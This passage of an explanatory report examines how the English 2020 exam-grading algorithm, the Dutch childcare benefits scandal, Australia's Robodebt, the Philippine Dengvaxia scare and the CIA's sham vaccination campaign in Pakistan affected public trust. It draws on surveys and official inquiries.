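Trust in the 2021 grades was almost as low as trust in the 2020 grades, although no algorithm was used to set them. Most of the apparent collapse in 2020 was therefore probably due to the absence of exams. The 2020 figure also didn't measure trust in the algorithm alone, because YouGov had reminded respondents that most students ended up with their teachers' grades. Memories of 2020 may still have made people more suspicious of the 2021 grades.

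Another survey suggests that people gave lower ratings simply because they were asked about a pandemic year. *Ofqual Public Sentiment 2021* (Piggott, Gosschalk and Webb, 2022) describes four rounds of YouGov polling between March and September 2021. People had less confidence in 2021 qualifications than in pre-pandemic ones, even for professional and basic-skills qualifications whose arrangements had hardly changed. Their view of pre-pandemic qualifications stayed broadly steady throughout.

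Public confidence also fell when teachers decided the grades. In March 2021, 46 per cent of the general public expected students to be graded fairly if everything went to plan. In September, 30 per cent thought they had been. Part of the fall may come from the change in wording, since only the March question included the condition that everything went to plan. But replacing the algorithm with human judgement did not settle the argument about fairness.

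The later results also make it less clear that general trust was unaffected. By the end of 2021, young people's overall confidence in A levels had risen again, but the share of the general public who agreed that GCSEs are trusted in general had fallen to 66 per cent. This fall is hard to attribute to the algorithm because it came after two summers without exams and more than a year after Ofqual had abandoned the model. The figures fit a slow loss of confidence in GCSEs at least as well as sudden damage in August 2020.

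### Trust in algorithms

Longoni and colleagues' experiments on algorithmic transference suggest that the affair would make people warier of other algorithms. Polls by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government advisory body, can test this because they were taken in late July, before the results came out, and again in mid-October. CDEI's *Public trust and transparency* (2020) reports that in July, 57 per cent of people knew that organisations use algorithms to support decisions about individuals. Of these, 19 per cent disagreed in principle with letting a "fair and accurate" algorithm help make such decisions. By October, awareness had risen to 62 per cent and disagreement to 23 per cent.

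CDEI concluded that attitudes had not changed dramatically. Opposition rose slightly, as transference predicts, but the question may have missed much of the damage because the pollsters asked people to assume that an algorithm would be fair and accurate. Someone who had just watched an algorithm get students' grades wrong would probably doubt that. A person could therefore lose all confidence in real government algorithms and still give the same answer in October as in July.

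A more alarming poll, conducted for BCS, the professional body for computing in Britain, followed the reversal. Research Live's *Most UK adults do not trust algorithms* reports that it surveyed 2,076 adults from 28 August to 1 September. BCS's *The public don’t trust computer algorithms to make decisions about them* reports that 53 per cent trusted no organisation to use algorithms when making judgements about them. Only 7 per cent trusted the use of algorithms in education.

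BCS had no earlier poll to compare these figures with, though they are often taken as a result of the exams affair. Education tied for last place with social services and the armed forces, which had nothing to do with the grades. People aged 18 to 24 were more likely to trust algorithms in education (16 per cent) than people over 55 (5 per cent), although they were closer in age to the students affected. The pattern looks more like a longstanding dislike of algorithms, strongest among older people, than a reaction to one scandal. In January 2021 a BCS director, quoted by WiredGov, blamed the grading model for a loss of public trust in the idea of algorithms making judgements about people, but the poll cannot establish that.

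The official review did not measure trust either. The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, interviewed the four exam regulators and studied their documents. Its report, *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, found that all four models had failed to win public confidence, but the evidence for this was the public outcry. The report does help explain the outcry. It criticised the regulators for saying too little about the models' limits, seeking too little outside statistical advice and rarely checking individual results before publication.

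The review also identified a key cause of the anger as the belief that the models had disadvantaged poorer students, although the regulators' analyses had found that gaps between groups did not widen. A case like Amina's helps reconcile the two. A model can leave the average gap between rich and poor students unchanged and still hold down the best student at a school with a weak record. A newspaper could easily find such a student even though an analysis of averages would not detect her.

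The clearest effect was on the government's willingness to use algorithms. Announcing the plans for 2021, the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, promised to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms". The Office for Statistics Regulation worried that other public bodies would avoid statistical models for fear of a similar backlash. Politicians may abandon a technology because they expect the public to distrust it, even if public attitudes have barely changed.

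### Trust in Ofqual and ministers

Nobody measured trust in Ofqual well. The yearly surveys covered the qualifications Ofqual regulates, but someone can trust GCSEs because employers accept them and still think poorly of the regulator, or not know it exists. The CDEI and BCS polls covered algorithms, and none of these surveys measured trust in Ofqual both before and after August 2020.

The closest evidence on this question is a poll that Bush (2020) reported in *A majority of UK voters think that teachers alone should set this* the day after the A-level results. It found that 52 per cent of people wanted grades to rest solely on teachers' judgement, without moderation by Ofqual. These people rejected what Ofqual was doing, but the poll does not show whether they doubted its competence or preferred to leave the decision to someone who knew the student.

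Pollsters asked more about ministers than about Ofqual, the exam regulator. On the day of the reversal, 75 per cent of 2,384 British adults said that the government had handled the results badly and 6 per cent said well, according to YouGov's *Do you think the UK government have handled the situation regarding pupils’* (2020). Walker (2020) reports that 40 per cent wanted Williamson to resign and 21 per cent wanted him to stay. These are strong judgements about one episode, but they do not show that trust fell, because many of the critics may already have distrusted the government. They also do not show that people held ministers more responsible than Ofqual, because the pollsters did not ask the same questions about the regulator.

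People who discussed the affair online blamed more than one party. Heaton and colleagues analysed the wording of 18,239 tweets to see whom the writers presented as acting, and found that they gave this role to the algorithm, the government and Ofqual. People who tweet about a scandal are unlikely to be typical, so the study cannot establish how the public as a whole divided the blame. The officials disagreed as well. The Independent reported that Williamson refused four times to say whether he had confidence in Collier, while Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, said in a statement quoted by The Canary that "the blame lies with us collectively".

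Ofqual may well have lost a great deal of trust. It designed the model, defended it and then abandoned it within days, and its chief regulator resigned. But without a measurement from before the results, it is impossible to say how much trust Ofqual lost, or whether it lost more than the exams did. CDEI polled the public in July and October 2020, and one extra question about Ofqual in each poll would have provided much of the answer.

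## What did the Dutch and Australian welfare scandals do to trust in the state?

England's calculated A-level grades stood for only four days, but welfare agencies in the Netherlands and Australia spent years demanding money from people who did not owe it before anyone stopped them. Both agencies were part of the state, and so were most of the bodies that should have intervened. The two scandals therefore help test whether distrust spreads from the agency using a system to the rest of the government.

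### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a childcare benefit. The tax authority pays it in advance, using the parents' estimates of their income and costs, and settles the difference later. In 2018 the public learned that the authority had for years wrongly labelled thousands of parents as fraudsters, stopped their benefits and demanded earlier payments back. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that this led to serious debt, divorces and the removal of children from their parents' custody.

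The authority automated the selection of people to check. From 2013 it used a model trained on earlier applications to score how likely each new one was to contain mistakes, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

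Many victims came under suspicion without the model, which did not decide what anyone owed. When investigators suspected a childminding agency of fraud, they sometimes stopped the benefits of every family that used it. NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023) quotes one speaker who insisted that the decisions "were not automated" and that someone had made them on purpose.

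A rule about repayment ruined families. Suppose a year of childcare cost €13,000, of which the benefit covered €12,000 and the parents had to pay €1,000, but they could prove only €900 of their payments. The tax authority would hold that they had failed to meet the conditions and reclaim the whole €12,000, whereas a proportionate rule would have reclaimed only a small part. If the tax authority also decided that they had acted with intent or gross negligence, it would refuse them an ordinary payment plan.

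The algorithm was a fairly small part of the Dutch scandal, though newspapers outside the Netherlands often describe the affair as an algorithm scandal. A fairer model would have put different families into the same trouble. The first conclusion of the Tweede Kamer's parliamentary inquiry report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024), was that wrong choices in making and applying the law laid the basis for much of the misery.

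### How Robodebt invented debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. Centrelink, the agency that pays most benefits, calculates a person's entitlement from their earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office holds only annual earnings. Robodebt divided the annual figure evenly across the year and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

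Suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 (the real rules were slightly more complicated). Mia is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year and correctly receives $6,500. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight, stops claiming, and earns $26,000 by the end of the year.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
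| Mia's real income per fortnight | $0 | $2,000 |
| Income after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $500 | $0 |
| Benefit due on her real income | $500 | $0 |
| Benefit due on averaged income, while claiming | $50 | Not claiming |

With an income of $1,000, Mia would have been due 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100), or $50. The scheme therefore calculates that Centrelink overpaid her by $450 in each of 13 fortnights and bills her $5,850, although she owes nothing.

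Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount all year, but it produces the largest errors for people who move in and out of work, and they are the people likely to claim unemployment benefits.

The policy behind the calculation did as much harm as the calculation. For years, officials had compared benefit records with tax records and treated mismatches as a reason to investigate, for instance by asking an employer for wage records. Robodebt removed most of that work and left people to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier. If Mia had lost hers, or the letter had gone to an old address, her debt was still based on the average.

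Robodebt was simple automation, not artificial intelligence. It used a division and a few subtractions, and it neither learned from data nor estimated anyone's risk of fraud. It is evidence of how people respond when a state automates decisions badly, but only indirect evidence of how they respond to AI.

The government eventually accepted that the scheme had no legal basis. In 2021, a federal judge approved a settlement and put the unlawful claims at more than A$1.7 billion against about 433,000 people. In 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

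### Who could have stopped them

The Dutch inquiry's main conclusion was that all three branches of government had been "blind to their inhumane and unjust treatment of citizens", according to the House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that the inquiry also blamed members of parliament for voting for bad laws and not trying to correct them, and found that they and journalists had encouraged each other to demand tougher policy on fraud.

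NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people* (2024) summarises the inquiry's view that the courts gave parents no protection. The Council of State, the highest court for most disputes with the government, upheld full repayment for years, until October 2019, so parents who appealed before then could expect judges to confirm the debt.

The Data Protection Authority identified the discrimination only after the model had been in use for years, which was too late for most of the victims. Its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, told the inquiry that the government's fraud policy had "massively and completely" violated people's fundamental rights, according to NL Times.

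The National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies, had warned about the harshness of fraud policy in reports since 2010, and told the inquiry that much suffering could have been prevented if the cabinet and parliament had taken them seriously. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote a memo advising that the authority had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on it.

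In Australia, government lawyers noticed the main legal problem before the scheme began. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 against using averaged income to establish debts unless parliament changed the law. The proposal that went to cabinet the next year still said no change to the law was needed. In 2018 the same department received a draft opinion from an outside law firm that the method was unlawful, and never asked the firm to finish it.

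Some members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals also ruled in 2017 that averaged income could not prove a debt. Centrelink accepted the rulings in those cases and did not appeal. Because the tribunal did not publish such decisions, other people whose debts were calculated the same way had no way to know about them. A Senate committee recommended suspending the scheme that same year, but ministers continued it.

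In a 2017 report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised the scheme's letters and the help available to recipients, but failed to settle whether the debts were lawful. Ministers then cited the report in the scheme's defence, which made it seem that the Ombudsman had found the debts lawful. The Royal Commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's investigators.

Anyone who followed either scandal closely had good reason to trust some overseers less and others more. The main trust surveys cannot show whether people's trust changed in this way, because they measure trust in the government or the public service as a whole.

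### The fall in Dutch trust

The share of people in the Netherlands who trusted the national government fell from 69 per cent in April 2020 to 29 per cent in September 2021, according to *Een longitudinale studie naar het afgenomen vertrouwen gedurende de coronapandemie* (2023), a study by Snel, Engbersen and colleagues of five surveys with 50,473 participants in total. The political crisis over the benefits scandal peaked midway through this period. A parliamentary committee published a damning report in December 2020, and the entire government resigned the following month, which DutchNews' *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021) describes as a gesture of responsibility.

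The timing of the surveys makes it hard to tell how much of the fall in trust was due to the scandal. They began in April 2020, when the pandemic had just reached Europe, and people tend to support their leaders when an outside threat appears. Some of the trust that the Dutch government lost was therefore trust it had only just gained. This doesn't account for the whole fall, since trust ended up well below its usual level before the pandemic.

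The timing of the decline gives some idea of how much the scandal contributed. Average trust fell in an almost straight line across five surveys, from 3.5 to 2.6 on a five-point scale. If the scandal had destroyed a great deal of trust at once, the sharpest drop should have come between the surveys of November 2020 and spring 2021, which were taken before and after the committee's report and the resignation. Five surveys are too few to rule out a modest drop that winter. They also can't rule out slower damage, because details of the scandal had been coming out since 2018.

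Dissatisfaction with pandemic policy followed a similar course, rising from 2.1 on a five-point scale in April 2020 to 2.8 a year later, then easing to 2.7. Trust also fell during the pandemic in other European countries, including Scandinavian ones, where the Dutch childcare benefits scandal is unlikely to have had much effect. Both facts suggest that the pandemic caused much of the Dutch decline.

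The pandemic does not explain the decline very well either. People who were unhappy with the government's pandemic policy trusted it less throughout, but their trust fell no faster than other people's. Snel and colleagues had expected a difference, and they admit that the factors they studied offered little insight into the cause. Trust also did not rise again afterwards. They suggest that people may have been losing confidence for years in politicians' ability to solve problems, which could have little to do with the pandemic. The scandal and the government's slow response to earthquake damage from gas extraction in Groningen could each have contributed to that loss.

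Researchers can also look for the scandal's effect by comparing the groups it hit hardest with everyone else. The authority disproportionately suspected people with a migration background. In the surveys, people with a non-Western migration background had slightly less trust from the beginning, by about 0.13 points after adjusting for education and other differences, and their trust then fell at the same rate as everyone else's.

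This is weak evidence against the scandal being the main cause. The group was only about 3 per cent of respondents, and most of its members were not victims. More than half of all respondents took part only once, so the researchers had to estimate the missing answers. They could easily have missed a somewhat steeper fall in such a small group.

The study did not measure people's views of the benefits scandal, or compare trust in the tax authority with trust in a body that had no part in it. It therefore cannot show how much of the 40-point fall the scandal caused. The figure also does not measure how a failed algorithm affects trust in a state.

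### What people think of the tax authority

More recent evidence covers the tax authority itself, although it concerns satisfaction rather than trust. *In contact of uit beeld* (Van Oudenhoven, 2026) reports a February 2025 survey by the Netherlands Institute for Social Research, a government research body. Of the people who had been in contact with the tax authority, 61 per cent were positive about it, compared with an average of 69 per cent for all the public bodies in the survey. Only law-enforcement bodies scored lower, at 49 per cent.

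The scandal may have contributed to this low position, but people have other reasons to dislike a body that takes their money. The agency that pays unemployment benefits scored almost the same, at 62 per cent. The result does show that several years after the scandal, most people who dealt with the authority had a good experience.

The survey also suggests why a scandal might affect victims and bystanders so differently. When people judged a public body from their own experience, 75 per cent approved of how it had acted, compared with 52 per cent when they relied on the experience of people they knew and 39 per cent when they relied on the media. Part of this gap must arise because the media rarely report ordinary, successful contact, so a person who has never needed childcare benefits hears about the benefits office mostly when it fails.

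Yet bad news about others may not lead people to do much. In an experiment in the same study, participants imagined that the government had harmed them, people they knew, or strangers in a news story. Harm to themselves increased their willingness to protest the most, while the news story had almost no immediate effect. Willingness to protest is not the same as trust, but if personal experience matters as much for trust, a scandal could severely damage the trust of tens of thousands of families while barely changing the national average.

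### Australian trust after Robodebt

Surveys offer little support for many Australians' belief that Robodebt did lasting damage to trust in government. Every few years the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asks people how much they trust their national government. In Australia, the share with high or moderately high trust rose from 38 per cent in 2021 to 46 per cent in 2023 and 51 per cent in 2025, when the average across the countries surveyed was 40 per cent. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *New OECD survey shows highest ever levels of trust in Australia's* announces the 51 per cent figure as a record.

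The Royal Commission held its hearings between the first two of these surveys, so trust rose while the scandal was getting more publicity than ever. But Australia changed its government in May 2022. The ministers responsible for Robodebt left office, and their opponents set up the inquiry. The scandal could therefore have led people who were furious about the scheme to trust the new government more than the old one.

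A survey about trust in the permanent public service is less exposed to this problem. The Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the government workforce, has asked people since March 2019 whether they can trust Australian public services. Its *Trust in Australian public services* (2024) found overall trust unchanged from the year before, even though the Royal Commission's report came out in July 2023. The 2025 edition found that trust had risen four points to 62 per cent, equalling its pandemic peak.

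Centrelink was the least trusted service in the 2023 survey, with 63 per cent of respondents calling it trustworthy. YourLifeChoices' *Public service departments you trust the most* called this unsurprising after Robodebt. A year later, Centrelink and the national disability scheme were the two least trusted services. In 2025, Centrelink was among five services where trust, satisfaction or both had increased by more than five points.

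Centrelink's low ranking may not be a result of Robodebt. In 2025, 65 per cent of respondents were satisfied with Centrelink, compared with 56 per cent for the disability scheme and 55 per cent for the child support service, neither of which ran Robodebt. The foreign affairs department, which most people know for issuing passports, scored 84 per cent. Services that decide whether people get money, or how much they must pay, seem to get lower ratings whether or not they have had a scandal.

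When respondents explained why their trust had changed, they mostly described their own dealings with services. Those whose trust had risen mentioned shorter waits, better websites and more helpful staff. One woman who had had a bad experience with Centrelink said she trusted public services more than a year earlier because she could now book a phone call instead of waiting on the line. These answers fit the Dutch finding about personal experience and suggest that routine service can matter more to most people than a scandal they only read about.

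The survey has two weaknesses that could hide damage from Robodebt. It began more than three years after the scheme did, so there is no earlier figure to compare with. Trust might have fallen sharply in 2016 and 2017, when the first large wave of letters went out, and then stayed low or recovered. The survey also asks people to rate only the services they have used in the past year, so Centrelink's score would leave out anyone who was frightened by a false debt and never went back.

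Trust has since weakened again. The Australian Public Service Commission (2026) reported that trust in every institution it asked about fell in June 2026, in most cases back towards February's level. In July, InDaily Queensland's *Trust among Australians drops to decade’s lowest point* (2026) covered an Australian National University poll of more than 3,500 adults. The welfare scheme ended in 2019, so it is unlikely to have caused a fall across all institutions in a single season. The largest decrease was for the electoral commission, which had no connection with the scheme.

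### Do people avoid the state afterwards?

In experiments, people became more reluctant to apply for benefits after reading about an algorithm's mistakes. There is little evidence that real scandals have this effect. In the Dutch survey of 2025, 5 per cent of people said that in the past year they had not used a benefit or subsidy they were entitled to. One respondent said they had not claimed money back for a course because the offer did not seem entirely trustworthy. Others may have found the forms too much trouble, and there is no comparable figure from before the scandal.

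The people who keep away from the government are often those with most to gain from public support. Respondents with little education, lower incomes or a migration background were more likely than others to keep away when dissatisfied, while graduates tended to complain through official channels. Van Oudenhoven warns that the government therefore hears less about the first group's problems. If a system wrongly accuses people who rarely complain, officials can mistake their silence for satisfaction.

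The compensation scheme provides better evidence of what victims do. Almost 70,000 parents have had their cases fully assessed, so distrust did not stop people from dealing with the government when there was money to recover. But Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that four out of five victims who seek compensation for further losses choose SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, over the finance ministry's own website. They do so even though both routes apply the same principles and the ministry can make an offer in a month, about a third of the time the foundation needs.

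This may be the closest thing to a behavioural measure of distrust in either scandal, since victims accept a delay to avoid the ministry. Parents may also choose the foundation because it lets them tell their story to a person, and people in the Netherlands generally prefer meeting an official to writing to one. Fewer may have used the website because it is newer and has not been open to every victim. Even so, the ministry had expected more parents to take the faster route.

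For some victims, no procedure may be enough to restore trust. Van Nispen (2024), who chaired the parliamentary inquiry, said when presenting its report that nothing can repair the feeling that the rule of law did not apply to you. Several victims had told the committee that the Netherlands could do nothing more for them and their children. Their testimony shows how deeply some victims lost trust, but not how common this was, because nobody measured the victims' trust before the tax authority accused them.

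### Compensation up to 2026

The Dutch government decided in 2020 to compensate the victims, expecting several thousand. By the end of 2025 it had recognised 43,753 and spent about €6.9 billion, according to the finance ministry's answers to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026). Every recognised victim receives at least €30,000, and those who completed a full assessment received about €40,400 on average.

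The compensation process has repeated some of the original faults. The compensation office at first rejected 14,805 parents whom it later recognised as victims. Judges ordered the office to decide by a set date 17,937 times, and it missed the deadline 14,083 times (79 per cent). The government aims to finish by the end of 2027, but in September 2026 the foundation was settling about 300 claims a month and needed to settle at least 675.

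In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that, according to seven people closely involved in the assessments, at least 20,000 of the compensated parents had not been victims. The office had recognised these parents as victims because it assumed that the tax authority had stopped their benefits without first sending a letter, which would have denied them a chance to respond. Records of the letters existed, and government auditors confirmed in 2026 that the records were accurate.

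According to NL Times, NRC's sources said that politicians and senior officials had blocked the use of these records because they feared being accused again of treating citizens unfairly. This suggests that a government that has lost trust by being too suspicious can become afraid to check claims. The ministry did not explicitly deny the findings, but said it could not give a reliable number without reassessing every file, and it will not ask for the money back. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that the mistake also delayed help for genuine victims.

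Victims have continued to find reasons to distrust the state. The government had promised to review the files of all children taken from affected families, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that this would not happen for the time being. Parents and children were angry.

On 25 November a court in The Hague ruled that the state had acted unlawfully towards the children of one victim. The government had reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 from their mother over eight years, and she had lost her home twice. The judges called the case exceptional even by the standards of this scandal, and said the ruling would not automatically apply to other children (Van Arendonk, *Rechter oordeelt*, 2026). They have yet to decide how much the state must pay.

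On 3 December, three members of parliament questioned the government about the judgment (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*). Sandra Palmen, the lawyer whose memo the tax authority ignored in 2017, is now the state secretary responsible for the compensation scheme.

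## Do medical scandals damage trust in products, doctors or health authorities?

Parents can refuse a vaccine and patients can stay away from a doctor, whereas few people can avoid the tax authority. Researchers can therefore study what people do after a medical scandal as well as what they tell pollsters. Economists have used this evidence to separate a scandal's effect from that of other events in the same years, which was not possible with the Dutch and Australian surveys. The effects on trust vary widely. Filipinos lost confidence in vaccines of every kind after the maker of a dengue vaccine issued a safety warning. In Britain, a family doctor murdered more than 200 patients, but two decades later the public trusted doctors more than it had in the early 1980s.

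### The dengue vaccine in the Philippines

Mosquitoes spread four types of dengue virus. A first infection is usually mild, but a second infection with a different type is more likely to kill. Scientific American's *How the World's First Dengue Vaccination Drive Ended in Disaster* describes one explanation, which researchers still dispute. Antibodies from the first infection may attach to the new virus without disabling it and help it enter the cells where it multiplies. If a vaccine acts like a first infection, it could make a child's first real infection more severe.

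In April 2016 the Philippine government began giving Dengvaxia, the first licensed dengue vaccine, to schoolchildren from the age of nine. It planned to give a million children three doses each. The vaccine alone cost more than the national vaccination programme had cost the year before. New medical products usually took three to five years to enter that programme, but Dengvaxia entered almost at once.

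The month before the dengue vaccination campaign started, the Manila clinical epidemiologists Antonio and Leonila Dans and other medical professionals warned the health secretary that the vaccine might endanger some children. In trials by the manufacturer, Sanofi Pasteur, vaccinated children aged two to five had been seven times as likely as unvaccinated ones to be hospitalized with serious dengue in the third year. The World Health Organization's advisory group on vaccines treated the danger as a theoretical possibility that needed more research, and soon advised that the vaccine was safe from the age of nine. The government relied on this all-clear, an overseer's statement that a product is safe enough to use. Antonio Dans later said that in the government's place, "I'd believe the WHO".

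Sanofi could not easily check the danger, because it had taken blood before vaccination from only 10 to 20 per cent of the children in its trials. It eventually used a new test that could detect earlier dengue infections in children who had already been vaccinated. In November 2017 the company announced that people who had never had dengue should not receive Dengvaxia. The government stopped the campaign the next month, after more than 830,000 children had received at least one dose.

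Most of these children were probably not at extra risk. *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees* estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of children in the target group had already had dengue. On that estimate, the vaccine increased the danger for roughly 125,000 to 166,000 children and gave the rest some protection. By September 2018, 154 vaccinated children had died of various illnesses, and doctors had confirmed dengue as the cause in 19 cases. Those 19 deaths do not establish that the vaccine made the disease worse, since it could also have failed to prevent infections that would have been fatal anyway.

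The public argument soon shifted largely from antibodies to politics. Rodrigo Duterte had succeeded Benigno Aquino as president in 2016, so his government was dealing with its predecessor's vaccination campaign. *Misinformation, infighting, backlash, and an ‘endless’ recovery* (Reñosa, Wachinger and colleagues, 2022) describes what followed. A blogger's viral post called the campaign a genocide against Filipino children. The Public Attorney's Office, a state body that provides free lawyers, investigated one child's death with a televised autopsy, though other sources argued that the child had already been ill. Some officials said that children had died because the previous government was corrupt. None of the original criminal charges had led to a conviction when the paper appeared.

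### Confidence in other vaccines

Heidi Larson, Kenneth Hartigan-Go and Alexandre de Figueiredo surveyed 1,500 Filipinos in 2018 and compared the answers with those from a 2015 survey, taken before the Dengvaxia campaign began. The questions were about vaccines in general, not Dengvaxia. *Dramatic drop in public confidence after Philippines dengue vaccine controversy*, a summary from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, gives the results.

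*Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake* (de Figueiredo, Simas and colleagues, 2020) used six Philippine surveys to estimate how much of the loss remained at the end of 2019, and found a partial recovery. The table shows the percentage who strongly agreed with each statement in 2015 and 2018, then the estimated fall in percentage points from November 2015 to December 2019.

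| Statement | 2015 | 2018 | Estimated fall by end of 2019 | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines are important | 93 | 32 | 23.0 | 7.4 to 37.4 |
| Vaccines are safe | 82 | 21 | 23.1 | 6.3 to 40.0 |
| Vaccines are effective | 82 | 22 | 23.7 | 8.5 to 39.7 |

Sanofi's warning concerned the safety of one vaccine, Dengvaxia, yet belief that vaccines are important and effective fell by as much as belief that they are safe. Learning that Dengvaxia could harm some children gave parents no new reason to doubt that the measles vaccine prevents measles, so the loss of trust went well beyond what the announcement justified. Larson said in Asian Scientist's *Making Vaccines About Science, Not Politics* (2018) that the team had expected some decline, but not such a dramatic one.

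These figures overstate how many people turned against vaccines, because they count only those who strongly agreed. Someone who moved from strong to moderate agreement adds as much to the fall as someone who came to believe that vaccines are dangerous. De Figueiredo and colleagues also combined surveys that worded the possible answers differently. They assumed that people with the strongest views would choose the extreme answer whatever the alternatives were, and they acknowledge that this needs testing.

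Confidence fell in other countries as well. In Indonesia, the share of people who strongly agreed that vaccines are safe fell by about 14 percentage points between 2015 and 2019. The comparison is imperfect because Indonesia had its own controversy over whether a measles vaccine was acceptable to Muslims, but it does show that Dengvaxia was not the only reason people in Asia were losing confidence in vaccines. Still, the Philippine fall was so large by 2018, and came so soon after the announcement, that the scandal is by far the most likely main cause.

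Larson described Sanofi's announcement as a spark that set off existing political tensions. The surveys cannot isolate the effect of the warning because the autopsy, the accusations of corruption and the decision to stop the campaign also happened between the two surveys.

### Did the scare cause the measles outbreak?

Vaccination in the Philippines fell after the dengue vaccine scare. In February 2018 a health undersecretary told Santos (2018), in *Dengue vaccine panic in Philippines*, that only 60 per cent of children were getting their scheduled vaccines, against a target of about 85 per cent. Outbreaks of measles and polio followed in 2019, but the scare may not fully explain them.

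The country also reported a national shortage of measles vaccine in 2018. *Mapping routine measles vaccination in low- and middle-income countries* attributes the fall in coverage, from 80 per cent in 2017 to 69 per cent in 2018, to both the shortage and parents' loss of confidence, without separating their effects.

Measles also spreads among children who missed the vaccine in earlier years. Suppose coverage had been 80 per cent for four years and then fell to 69 per cent. Out of every 100 children born each year, 20 would have missed the vaccine in each of the first four years and 31 in the fifth. That makes 111 unvaccinated children, compared with 100 if coverage had stayed the same. The drop in 2018 would have added only about a tenth to the number at risk, although unvaccinated children often live near each other, which makes an outbreak more likely than if they were spread evenly.

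The Philippines had a serious measles problem long before the Dengvaxia scare. *Progress Toward Measles Elimination* describes a resurgence in 2013 and 2014 that spread to other countries, and according to Fortune, Philippine immunisation coverage was already dangerously low before Dengvaxia. Vaccination has also fallen less sharply than confidence did in surveys. *Bridging the Gap*, which compares two decades of vaccination in Cambodia and the Philippines, finds that the share of Filipino children completing their vaccines against tuberculosis, diphtheria and polio has declined only slightly since 2017.

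Distrust probably did more harm by hindering efforts to reach children who had missed their vaccines. When health workers tried to run a measles campaign in communities, some mothers feared it was a trick to give their children Dengvaxia. Parents also began to refuse deworming tablets at school, and one official told Reñosa and colleagues that coverage fell from 63 to 32 per cent after the scare. Those figures are one person's recollection, but a shortage of measles vaccine cannot explain why parents refused deworming tablets.

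The scare therefore probably made the measles outbreak worse, but a large outbreak could have happened without it. Behaviour changed much less than attitudes. Strong agreement that vaccines are safe fell by 61 points, while measles coverage fell by 11 points, partly because of a vaccine shortage. Many parents evidently had their children vaccinated despite their doubts.

### Parents blamed the schools

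The deworming figure is also evidence about which institutions lost trust. Schools had handed out the tablets and hosted the dengue campaign. The 19 policymakers whom Reñosa and colleagues interviewed in 2020 mostly agreed that hesitancy mainly affected vaccines given in schools or through community campaigns. Parents' distrust seems to have spread to other products partly because they were given in the same settings as the dengue vaccine.

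Reñosa and colleagues conclude that the Department of Education lost more credibility than the Department of Health, which had introduced the vaccine. Teachers had not developed, approved or chosen the vaccine, but an education official explained that parents were angry with the people they could see. If this is right, much of the distrust fell on the organisation that delivered the vaccine and had the least influence over its safety, rather than on the vaccine's overseers.

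This conclusion is tentative because nobody surveyed trust in the two departments before and after the scandal. Education officials had an interest in presenting themselves as scapegoats. The lead author and the interviewers worked for the research arm of the Department of Health, so interviewees may have been reluctant to criticise that department to them. Their institute had also taken part in a Dengvaxia trial, though they had not been involved.

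*Acceptability of the dengue vaccination among parents in urban poor communities* compares interviews with 12 parents before the vaccine's suspension to group discussions among 41 people afterwards. Before the suspension, parents said they trusted public health institutions and health workers' recommendations. Afterwards, they were afraid for their children and blamed themselves. One felt guilty for having insisted on the vaccine when the child did not want it. A parent who feels this way may refuse the next vaccine to avoid repeating the mistake, even without forming any opinion of the regulator.

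### The CIA's vaccination campaign in Pakistan

In July 2011 Pakistanis learned that the CIA had used a vaccination campaign as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden. The vaccines themselves worked as they should. But the Taliban had been trying to discredit vaccines since the early 2000s, and the news that doctors had taken part in espionage made its claims more believable.

*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) compared districts as well as years to separate the effect of the revelation from that of other events in Pakistan. The researchers expected parents in places with more support for Islamist parties to be more likely to believe the Taliban. If the revelation mattered, vaccination should have fallen further in those districts than elsewhere.

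The method is called difference-in-differences. The figures below are invented to show how it works.

| District | Vaccinated, born before the revelation | Vaccinated, born after it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More Islamist support | 60% | 42% | −18 points |
| Less Islamist support | 66% | 62% | −4 points |

The second district shows what might have happened in the first without the Taliban's influence. Subtracting its change from the change in the first district gives −18 − (−4), or −14 points, about 23 per cent of the starting rate of 60. This subtraction removes the effects of permanent differences between the districts and of anything that reduced vaccination equally in both.

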